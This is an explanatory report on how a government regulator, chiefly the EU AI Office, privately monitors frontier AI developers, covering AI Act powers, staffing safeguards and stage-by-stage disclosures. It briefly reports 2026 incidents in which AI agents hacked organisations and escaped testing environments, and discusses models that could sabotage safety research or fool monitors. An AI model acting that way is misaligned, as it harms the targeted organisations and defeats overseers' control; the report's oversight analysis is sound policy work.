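# Confidential bilateral monitoring of frontier AI developers by a government regulator: design, staffing and safeguards

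## What confidential bilateral monitoring is and why a regulator would use it

Confidential bilateral monitoring is a way for a government regulator to supervise the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its officials meet each company regularly to track which models it is building and how it keeps them safe. The meetings are bilateral because only the regulator and one company take part, and confidential because the regulator neither publishes what it hears nor passes it to competitors. They are meant to keep officials informed over months and years, although something officials learn may later lead to a formal investigation.

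The main working example is in the European Union. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. A company that trains such a model is a developer, which the Act calls a "provider" once it places the model on the EU market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies and calls its working exchanges with individual developers "technical compliance dialogue".

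The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, used to measure computing work), according to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. These duties have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (Farrell and Emborg, 2024) says the AI Office developed the Code with a wide range of stakeholders.

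A foundation model is trained on broad data, and developers can adapt it to many uses. Most foundation models fall under the EU's general-purpose category, according to RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*. The UK government defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

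### Few developers, and what only they know

A regulator can manage regular private meetings with the makers of the leading AI models because there are so few of them. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, observed that only a few well-resourced actors worldwide had released such models. *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown*, published in September 2023 by The Future Society, a non-profit working on AI governance, counted about 10 providers of cutting-edge general-purpose models and about 14 providers of less advanced ones, six of which were also in the top group. It also counted more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, the products built on such models. A regulator could assign a small team to each of ten companies, but not to each of 400.

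That count is now three years old, and any such count depends on the definition used. The British definition moves with the state of the art, which keeps the group small, while a fixed compute threshold covers more companies as training runs grow, unless somebody raises it. The Future Society held that the generality of a model's capabilities predicts its risk quite well, and proposed training compute as a stand-in until better measures exist. Google disagreed in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), warning legislators that thresholds might be poor proxies for risk in such a young field of research and asking them to reject a special tier for "general purpose systems at scale".

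Google had an obvious interest in the outcome, but its doubt about thresholds has some support among people who favoured regulation. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, suggested a very large amount of compute as an initial way to identify the models in question, but added that better data and new algorithms can also produce state-of-the-art performance. A regulator that relies on meetings has no regular contact with developers below the threshold, so if the threshold is badly set, the regulator may hear of a dangerous capability only after release.

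The arrangement is attractive because a company knows things about its own model that nobody outside can see. It knows when a training run starts, which data goes into it and how the model performs in internal tests long before the public can try it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body based in London and Brussels, described a "significant information asymmetry" between governments and developers. As a first remedy, the institute's *An EU AI Act that works for people and society* (2023) proposed that developers notify the regulator when they begin large training runs and disclose their compute and the results of capability evaluations. Officials could use the compute and evaluation results to identify which models are likely to bring risk, and early notice would give them time to prepare.

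This information also goes out of date quickly. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in use, and that capabilities can spread rapidly to other actors. They therefore advised developers to repeat their risk assessments whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges after release. A regulator that reads one file at release and then waits for the next model would miss these later developments.

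*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues for close supervision on similar grounds. It assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Under these conditions, a detailed rulebook can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends that the law at first set mostly broad principles, that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up regulatory capacity.

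Regular meetings suit a regime based on principles because an official can't use a checklist to assess compliance with a principle like "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". The official has to ask what the company has done, why it considers this sufficient and what would change its mind, and then ask again when the next model arrives. However, principles cost more to enforce than specific rules and leave developers less certain whether they comply. Schuett and colleagues accepted that people who dispute their assumptions might prefer an approach that relies more on rules.

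Meetings narrow the gap in knowledge but do not close it, because the company still chooses what to present and an official who lacks the expertise to question a test result will learn little from hearing it. If regulators have limited expertise, as assumed, they have reason to hold the meetings but also to be cautious about what they learn from them.

### How monitoring differs from other tools

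Public disclosure gives everyone the same information. Under the AI Act, for example, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they used for training. Researchers, journalists and copyright holders can read the summary and dispute it, which they could not do if it were shared only in a private meeting. But a company will not publish some information, such as a working method for getting round its model's safeguards, and a regulator should not want it to. A company also cannot publish a trade secret without destroying it, because a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

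A request for information is a formal written demand for documents or answers, with a stated legal basis and a deadline. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission send such requests to providers of general-purpose models. A request creates a record, and a misleading answer can lead to a fine, whereas a remark in a meeting may leave no record. But officials must know what to ask for. They cannot demand the results of an internal test they have never heard of, and they would often learn of such a test through ordinary conversation.

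Testing produces evidence that depends less on the company's word. Evaluators give the model tasks and measure what it does. For instance, the European Commission has set aside one part of an AI Office technical assistance tender for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A good test can show what the tested version of a model can do under the test conditions, but it does not reveal what the company plans to release next or whether many of its safety staff have left.

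In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer with access close to that of an employee. The closest familiar example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. In the European debate of 2023, the nearest equivalent was the Parliament's proposal for unannounced on-site inspections, which the Ada Lovelace Institute supported. An inspector who visits for a day sees much less than one who stays, but both can look for themselves, whereas an official in a bilateral meeting mostly hears the developer's account.

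Bilateral monitoring also differs from meetings with the industry as a group. The Commission runs a Signatory Taskforce for companies that have signed the Code of Practice. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that participants at the taskforce's third meeting discussed how providers should anticipate systemic risks, including a proposal that they estimate when future systems might pass certain risk levels. Competitors can discuss together how to make such estimates, but a company that shared its estimate for an unreleased model would reveal to its rivals how far along it is.

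### Two dangers

An official who meets several developers in private learns what each most wants to hide from the others, and can leak it by accident. For example, one company might explain a cheaper way of training its model, and the official might later ask a rival whether it has considered something similar. The first company then loses an advantage, though the official may not notice having revealed anything. Leaks also reduce what the regulator learns, because a developer that expects them will share only what the law requires.

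The other danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator gradually starts to serve the industry it supervises at the public's expense. This can happen without bribery. Officials may see the same few people every month, rely on them to explain the technology and hope to work for them one day, and so come to share the industry's view of what is reasonable. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare what the company said with how the regulator responded. The regulator and the industry also draw on the same small pool of experts. *Frontier AI Regulation*, for example, had contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as from universities and think tanks. This suggests that a regulator's potential recruits will often have ties to the companies it supervises, though it is not evidence of capture.

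Confidentiality rules, single-model assignment and cooling-off periods each deal with a different part of the problem. Confidentiality rules govern what everyone at the regulator may disclose, and to whom. They work best against deliberate or careless disclosure, but do little to stop an official from drawing on confidential knowledge without meaning to. Single-model assignment limits what any one official knows by having each official handle confidential information about only one model, and so about only one developer. An information barrier supports this with rules and technical controls, such as separate access to files, that stop one team's information from reaching another team in the same organisation.

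During a cooling-off period, a person who moves between regulator and industry may not take certain jobs or handle certain files for a fixed time. The restriction on files prevents a recruit who worked for a developer from handling cases about that developer or its competitors. The restriction on jobs makes it less tempting for a serving official to please a future employer, and it gives the confidential information the official knows some time to become outdated.

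The safeguards can also work against each other. Single-model assignment protects secrets by tying an official to one company, but after years of dealing only with that company, the official has had more chance to grow attached to it and has no others to compare it with. A regulator that adopts the rule to prevent leaks therefore needs to pay more attention to capture and find another way to compare safety practices across developers.

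### The proposals of 2023

The idea of a standing exchange between a regulator and the leading developers took shape in Europe during negotiations over the AI Act. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The amended text, the Parliament's *AI act*, contained a new Article 56b on the tasks of a future AI Office. Under point (o), the office would monitor foundation models and "organise a regular dialogue with the developers of foundation models" about their compliance. Under point (q), it would "institutionalize regular dialogue" with providers that also covered industry best practices for self-governance.

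Point (q) let national supervisory authorities, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the organisations that check whether products conform to EU law) attend and contribute to every such meeting, whereas the later arrangement uses closed bilateral talks. The European Parliament also wanted to apply the EU's rules on public access to documents to the office's files, and to bar members of the office's management board from holding conflicting positions or commercial interests. The articles on the office's tasks, accountability and board contain no cooling-off period or rule on how to assign staff to companies.

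In July, Anderljung and colleagues listed regulators' "visibility" into frontier development as one of three building blocks of regulation, along with setting safety standards and creating mechanisms to ensure compliance. They named disclosure regimes, monitoring processes and whistleblower protections as ways to achieve visibility. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a set of recommendations called *AI Act Trilogues* (2023). It took up the idea of dialogues with providers and proposed that they cover planned releases of increasingly sophisticated systems. It also recommended that the AI Office consult civil society in those dialogues, which would have made them even more open.

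The Future Society's blueprint followed on 27 September. It contributed a tiered system, in which the full set of requirements would apply only to the roughly ten companies at the top. The published summary refers to enforcement measures but contains no proposal for non-public meetings or for staffing a regulator. The Ada Lovelace Institute came closer to continuous supervision that autumn. It suggested a "supervisory examination" system, in which authorities would assess and oversee what regulated companies do, and argued that central EU regulators could use their powers to obtain "direct, continuous and high-value information" from companies. But it favoured holding regular discussions in permanent sub-groups that included both developers and other stakeholders.

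Privacy was thus largely absent from these early European proposals, several of which sought to involve more people. The compromise that legislators reached in December 2023 settled whom to supervise most closely. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the deal as taking elements of substance from the Parliament and its structure from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, and as placing additional obligations on models with systemic risk. The Parliament had wanted the AI Office to be an independent body with its own legal personality, but it became part of the Commission.

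## Legal powers and voluntary agreements behind the meetings

The AI Office can invite a developer to a meeting, but the AI Act's provisions on supervising general-purpose models do not expressly require it to attend. Article 53 requires providers to cooperate with the Commission as necessary when it exercises its powers, and officials could argue that this includes attending meetings.

A more practical reason for developers to attend the meetings is that the Commission can turn an unanswered question into a formal demand and fine a company that ignores it. The duties on developers began to apply in August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began only on 2 August 2026. For the year in between, the office relied on goodwill and on the companies' knowledge that enforcement would follow.

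### The steps in the AI Act

The lowest step is monitoring under Article 89, which lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to check whether providers comply with the Act and keep to any approved code of practice (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The wording is broad enough to cover regular private meetings, even with companies the office does not suspect of any wrongdoing.

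The same article gives downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, a right to complain about the model's provider, so the office can learn about a model from the developer's customers as well as from the developer. They must give reasons and identify themselves, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. According to *Recital 162*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the office may also investigate possible infringements on its own initiative after monitoring, so a company's answers in a routine meeting could lead to an inquiry.

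In the consolidated text that the European Commission publishes, three articles allow but do not require the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" before the Commission takes the formal step of requesting information (Article 91), access to a model (Article 92) or corrective measures (Article 93). None of these articles uses the term "technical compliance dialogue", which is the office's name for exchanges that can go on for months with no formal step planned.

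A request for information under Article 91 must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, specify the information required, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission may ask for the documentation that the Act obliges providers to keep, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider "shall supply" what the Commission requests. A company may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they write. If the answers are not enough to assess compliance, the office may evaluate the model under Article 92.

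Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure: steps to comply with the Act's general duties, mitigation of a systemic risk, and restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so officials alarmed by something they hear in a meeting would first have to evaluate the model. The article does not set this condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only meet the general requirement of being necessary and appropriate.

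During the structured dialogue, a developer can also offer to settle by mitigating a systemic risk. The Commission can then make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the rules. Developers therefore have a reason to talk even late in a dispute, because a commitment they draft themselves will probably suit them better than a measure the Commission drafts.

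Under *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the relevant rules of the Act, fails to comply with a request for information or answers it incorrectly, fails to carry out a requested measure, or refuses access for an evaluation. Declining a meeting is not a ground for a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed amount matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Lawfare gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or denying access, but the consolidated text sets the same maximum for every ground.

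Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. It must also take account of commitments the company has made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office also supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. For these systems, it can interview people and inspect the provider's premises, according to the legal commentary site Mondaq. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such power of inspection for the models themselves. Officials could therefore enter a developer's offices to investigate a chatbot, but not to investigate the underlying model.

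### A year of duties without powers

The European Commission describes its approach in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a page it wrote before August 2026. From August 2025 the AI Office had received information from providers of the most advanced models and held technical compliance dialogues with them to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The office regards these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and clarifying questions. It expected to continue and perhaps intensify them after August 2026, and to use its formal powers if dialogue was "not sufficient".

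This is the office's assessment of its own work. It includes neither the number of meetings nor an example of a developer changing a practice because of one, so outsiders cannot tell from it how well the dialogues worked.

Developers had some incentives to take part even before anyone could fine them. When the duties began to apply, the Commission promised that companies signing the Code of Practice would benefit from "reduced burden and increased legal certainty", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026), quotes the Commission's guidelines, which warn that providers outside an approved code may receive more requests for information and model access because the office will know less about how they comply. It names Meta as a company that declined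 to sign. A developer that signs and stays in contact with the office can therefore hope for fewer formal demands later.

These incentives had limited effect on the biggest companies. On 24 March 2026 Bertuzzi reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an AI Office official, some smaller providers were forthcoming but larger ones were hesitant to share information. The official cited the summaries of training content, which the Act already required providers to publish. If large developers held back a document the law required, they had little reason to volunteer more sensitive material in a private meeting. The complaint comes from one unnamed official whose office was about to gain stronger powers, but later reporting on missing summaries supports it.

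The talks of May 2026 were more mixed. Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to carry out cyberattacks worried governments, and had given access only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. According to CNA, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 May that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet discussed possible access to its models. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model, which The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* identifies as GPT-5.5 Cyber.

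This does not prove that meetings achieve little without powers, because Regnier would not confirm that the Commission had ever asked Anthropic for access. The two companies also faced the same law and the same lack of sanctions, so the law cannot explain why they behaved differently. The Decoder adds that the British AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory powers, had already tested Mythos. Developers evidently also grant access when no regulator can compel them, perhaps because they value an institute's expertise, trust it with secrets or want to compare well with a rival.

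Anthropic later offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on*. The Commission's powers had not yet taken effect, but Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President for technology, was already pointing out that requests for information and, where necessary, model access would become mandatory in August. The public record does not show whether Anthropic anticipated the obligation or had simply finished negotiating about security.

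### The first formal requests

When the powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office had a channel for complaints from downstream providers and another for whistleblowers who work with developers, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Officials can use both to learn things that a developer leaves out of a meeting. The AI Office was also gaining 38 staff, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

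In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had hacked another company, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said both companies had told the Commission privately before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the companies would report more information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

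The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, almost certainly on the 24th. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press was already reporting the requests on 26 August, when Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week" (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

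The questions on safety and security covered four subjects, by Virkkunen's account:

- how developers protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- how they act on safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

On copyright, Virkkunen said that the Commission had also contacted developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

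The Commission has not named the recipients. Euractiv and Mondaq describe two sets of requests: one on safety to some developers of the most advanced models, and one on copyright to more than 30 companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives a single total of more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, citing a Commission spokesman. These accounts are consistent if most companies received only the general questions. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their special duties, which supports this reading.

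Some developers received no safety request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in "very close dialogue" with them. Her remark is the clearest public evidence that a developer that answers questions privately in the meetings may avoid a written demand with a deadline and a possible fine. But outsiders cannot check whether the companies that received no request had given better answers or merely had better relations with the office.

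The legal form of the requests has caused some confusion because, as Mätzler reports, they were titled "Simple request for information". In the AI Act's separate procedure for AI systems, as Mondaq explains, a company need not answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading reply. The company must answer only if the Commission makes the request by formal decision. Article 91, which governs requests about models, does not distinguish between the two kinds of request. It requires the provider to supply the information, and Article 101 lists failure to comply as a ground for a fine. If the August requests rest on Article 91, as Mondaq indicates, they were binding despite their title.

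The Commission seems likely to be patient in practice. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a further request, after which the company risks a fine. Articles 91 and 101 do not require a second request, so this step appears to be a matter of procedure or policy.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Some of these companies had ignored informal questions, which suggests that a formal demand can get a reply when an informal request fails. The comparison is rough because the hacking incidents had meanwhile raised political pressure on every developer, and nobody outside the Commission can judge how complete the replies are.

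### A dispute over unreleased models

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. The AI Office sent the two companies requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article. These may be the August requests rather than new ones, because the subjects Virkkunen listed in October match the August ones. Either way, the case followed the steps the AI Office had described, from private notice to voluntary documents to a formal demand.

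Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to such incidents, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The models escaped from testing environments, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A developer could argue that a model under test falls outside the Act until its release.

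Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act partly supports her view, since providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can be well before release. Whether the law covers unreleased models matters for bilateral monitoring because, if it does not, the regulator depends on developers to volunteer early notice of them.

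The dispute remained open in the autumn. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside representatives, on its enforcement work on 16 November. Reporting up to early December describes requests and replies but no fines and no corrective measures under Article 93. These stronger powers have therefore influenced developers only as a threat so far.

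### Arrangements in Britain and the United States

Other governments also talk to the same developers in private, with different legal backing.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who is covered | Is participation compulsory? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical compliance dialogue | AI Act, Article 89 (monitoring) | Providers of general-purpose models, chiefly the most advanced | No express duty to attend | None for declining, but a formal request may follow |
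| EU request for information | AI Act, Article 91 | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Yes | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Agreement with the developer | Developers that agree to testing | No | None |
| US federal framework (as planned in July 2026) | Executive order of June 2026 | Developers that take part | No | None known in the framework; the government has used export controls separately |
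| California | SB 53, a state law | Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Yes, for written reports and publication | Up to $1 million per violation |

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models but does not regulate them. It cannot demand a document, order a change or fine anyone, so a developer that dislikes its findings can stop cooperating. Yet it can obtain access that a regulator lacks, as the Mythos case shows. A company may speak more freely to evaluators who cannot punish it. The institute has to keep offering something useful, such as skilled testing, to be invited back, and a developer may well withdraw when an unfavourable result would harm it most.

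The US federal government also chose a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order required his administration to release a voluntary framework by 1 August 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*. But the government had already intervened without one. In June it imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model, according to a Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal in July. Both companies called the government's moves excessive.

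Talks under such conditions are voluntary only in a narrow sense. A developer that refuses to cooperate does not know which power the government might use against it, or when. This uncertainty could make a company more willing to talk than a published scale of fines would, but the company cannot tell how much cooperation is enough. Under the EU system, it can at least look up what a request must contain and how large the fine for not answering may be.

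Industry complaints about this uncertainty helped produce a proposal for a permanent regulator. Claims Journal reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent agency reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that supervises brokerage firms under the commission's authority. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a similar proposal, in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay for the experts' salaries and computing power.

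Such a body could probably afford better experts than a government department, but the companies it supervised would also fund it and help to set its standards. In July the White House was still reviewing the plan. How the agency would be funded and what kind of assessments it would carry out were still undecided.

California relies on written disclosures instead of meetings. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also send that office regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law thus expressly covers internal models, whose status under EU law is disputed.

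The state can fine a large developer that fails to report or breaks its own published framework. A fine of $1 million per violation would matter little to a company with billions in revenue, and the bad publicity might do it more harm. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Kodama and Chen describe them, neither law provides for regular conversations in which an official could ask a developer what its written report means.

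## What the meetings cover and when they take place

The questions an official can usefully ask a developer depend on the model's stage of development. Before training, the company has only plans and predictions. During training it has partial test results, and after release it can see how people use the model. The Commission regards all of this as the life of one model, which begins with the main pre-training run (the long first run that gives a model its general abilities) and includes every later change by the same developer.

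Nearly every topic mixes information that bears on safety with details that mainly a competitor would value. An official needs to know that a training run will use ten times as much computing power as the last one, but not what the company paid for its chips. The table suggests how to separate the two at each stage. Some details in the third column may still become relevant, for example when an official suspects that the company has left something out.

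| Stage | Information that serves safety | Commercial detail the regulator can usually do without | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Dates, estimated compute, types of data with dangerous uses, predicted capabilities, security, testing plans | Prices of chips and power, data suppliers and licence terms | Head of research, head of security |
| During training | Results compared with predictions, surprises, changes of plan, security breaches | The training recipe, the exact mixture of data | Training lead, head of evaluations |
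| Internal use before release | Tasks, autonomy, human review, monitoring, abilities that public models lack | Detailed workflows, exact division of computing power between projects | Engineering lead, head of safety monitoring |
| Release decision | Reasons for accepting the risk, what would change them, outside evaluators' findings | Pricing, marketing plans, launch partners | The executive who decides, chief risk officer |
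| After release | Changes in abilities, tools or use, patterns of misuse, failing safeguards | Customer lists, revenue by product | Head of product, misuse team |
| Incident | Harm, chain of events, the model's part in it, response, causes | Victims' business data, unrelated code | Incident lead, head of security |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes these people easier to find, because signatories agree to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the company. Under the arrangement the Code treats as sufficient, executives who run research or products also manage the resulting risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not run that part of the business. Officials should hear from both, because the head of research knows the model better and the risk officer has less reason to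 defend the launch date.

### Before and during training

The first deadline can arrive before there is a model to test. The AI Act, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, gives a provider at most two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for the most capable category, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Companies reserve computing power long before a large run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total in advance and to notify it if the estimate exceeds 10^25 operations. One way to make the estimate is to multiply four numbers:

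C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed the chips reach. The company reports the result to two significant figures and explains its method. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%.

Such a notice contains little beyond the size of the run. If the company argues that its model is too weak to belong in the category, the Commission learns more, because it expects supporting evidence such as forecast test scores. The company cannot avoid this classification by pointing to planned safeguards. If it does not contest the classification, officials have to learn about the rest of the plan from conversation or other documents.

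At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training. They also promised to share with trusted actors, such as their home governments, the details they could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposed eight items that a company could share before a run:

- the expected start and end dates
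- the expected compute
- a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains and how the company prevents tampering
- the predicted capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold
- how the company will watch for risks during training
- the location, owner, energy source and capacity of the computing cluster
- physical, personnel and cyber security
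- who will test the model, with what resources and for how long

Officials can check the dates, compute, data and predicted capabilities against one another. Researchers have found "scaling laws", regular relationships between what goes into a training run and how well the model performs. If a company plans a very large run on a very large dataset but predicts only a modest improvement, it has either made a mistake or left something out, and officials should ask which.

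The dates also help a government testing institute schedule its staff. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with a model before release. The institute therefore needs to know months ahead when training will end, or its staff may be busy with another company's model.

Belfield answers the objection that this would burden companies by arguing that they already have the information, because a run this expensive takes a lot of planning. Secrecy is a stronger objection. A competitor could use the dates and compute to estimate costs and the likely release date, and a dataset can be valuable partly because rivals don't know it exists. But officials can often get what they need without the sensitive part. For example, to assess biological risk, they need to know whether the data includes sequences from dangerous viruses, but not who supplied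 it or at what price.

His proposal is a reasoned list that no regulator had tried, and he wrote it with developers' home governments in mind. The AI Office is a foreign regulator for most of the leading developers, and an American company may prefer to discuss its data centre defences with American officials. The Code partly allows for this by letting developers redact parts of their model reports where national security law requires it.

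Signatories of the Code also write a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how they manage systemic risk. It must include an estimate of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached. The company must finalise the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it. Officials should discuss the estimates at every regular meeting. If a company moves an estimate a year earlier, something in its research has probably gone better than expected, and officials should find out what.

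Once training starts, signatories run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they set themselves, for instance after a certain amount of compute. The Code sets no deadline for reporting the results to the AI Office, so officials may first see them months later, in the report that accompanies release. Regular contact is therefore most useful as an addition to the written duties at this stage. Belfield points out that scaling laws are inexact, and an unexpected result halfway through training can still lead the company to tighten security, plan more tests or postpone the launch. The Commission already encourages informal cooperation during training. It could agree with each company beforehand to hold a call if a result exceeds the prediction by a certain margin.

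Safety information is hardest to separate from trade secrets when a company discovers a much cheaper way to train models. Few facts are worth more to a rival, but the discovery also affects safety because more companies could then build dangerous models, some using too little compute to reach the legal threshold. The Code mentions such advances among the information for the report at release. During training, officials could usually do their work knowing how much the method saves, without learning how it works.

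### Internal use before release

A company can use a model internally long before releasing it to the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on models that perform "privileged" tasks, such as AI research, producing training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the company's core systems. A faulty or compromised model could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data for its successor. The paper also covers models sold to the public, because they can do the same damage when given these tasks.

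They sort what a regulator should know into four categories, each with its own commercial risk:

- **Capabilities:** how the model differs from public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research and how much of the company's internal computing it uses. This can reveal research strategy or the existence of a new model.
- **Usage:** which tasks the model performs, whether it works alone for seconds or for days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. This can reveal how the company organises its work.
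- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the model, and whether staff have tried to make the model fool the monitors. Details could help an attacker.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access and what happens after a warning sign. The main danger here is embarrassment.

The proposed solution is to publish summaries and give regulators the sensitive detail, which removes some of the commercial risk. For example, if a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, its rivals might hurry to do the same, but they would not see a private report to a regulator. The company could also report a normalised figure, so that officials see the trend but not the exact amounts. However, confidentiality does not protect a company from the regulator's own reaction to weak practices, which may be what the company fears most.

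Charnock and colleagues recommend four questions for developers worried about the burden, judging them the most useful for the least risk. They cover what behaviour the company watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. An official could cover these in an hour and then ask about specifics. For example, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview for alignment problems before using it widely inside the company. An official could ask which results would have stopped that deployment and who had the authority to stop it.

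According to Kodama and Chen, developers must submit summaries of internal risk under California's SB 53 every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule in writing. New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential summaries each quarter.

Charnock and colleagues would add reports on changes, so that a company reports whenever its internal use changes significantly or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce. Reporting on changes gives the regulator more information, but it depends on the company to notice and admit that a change matters, and it could encourage rushed reports. Charnock and colleagues leave the meaning of "significant" partly open, but favour a new report when a change undermines the company's previous argument that the model is safe, or when the model is given a new privileged task.

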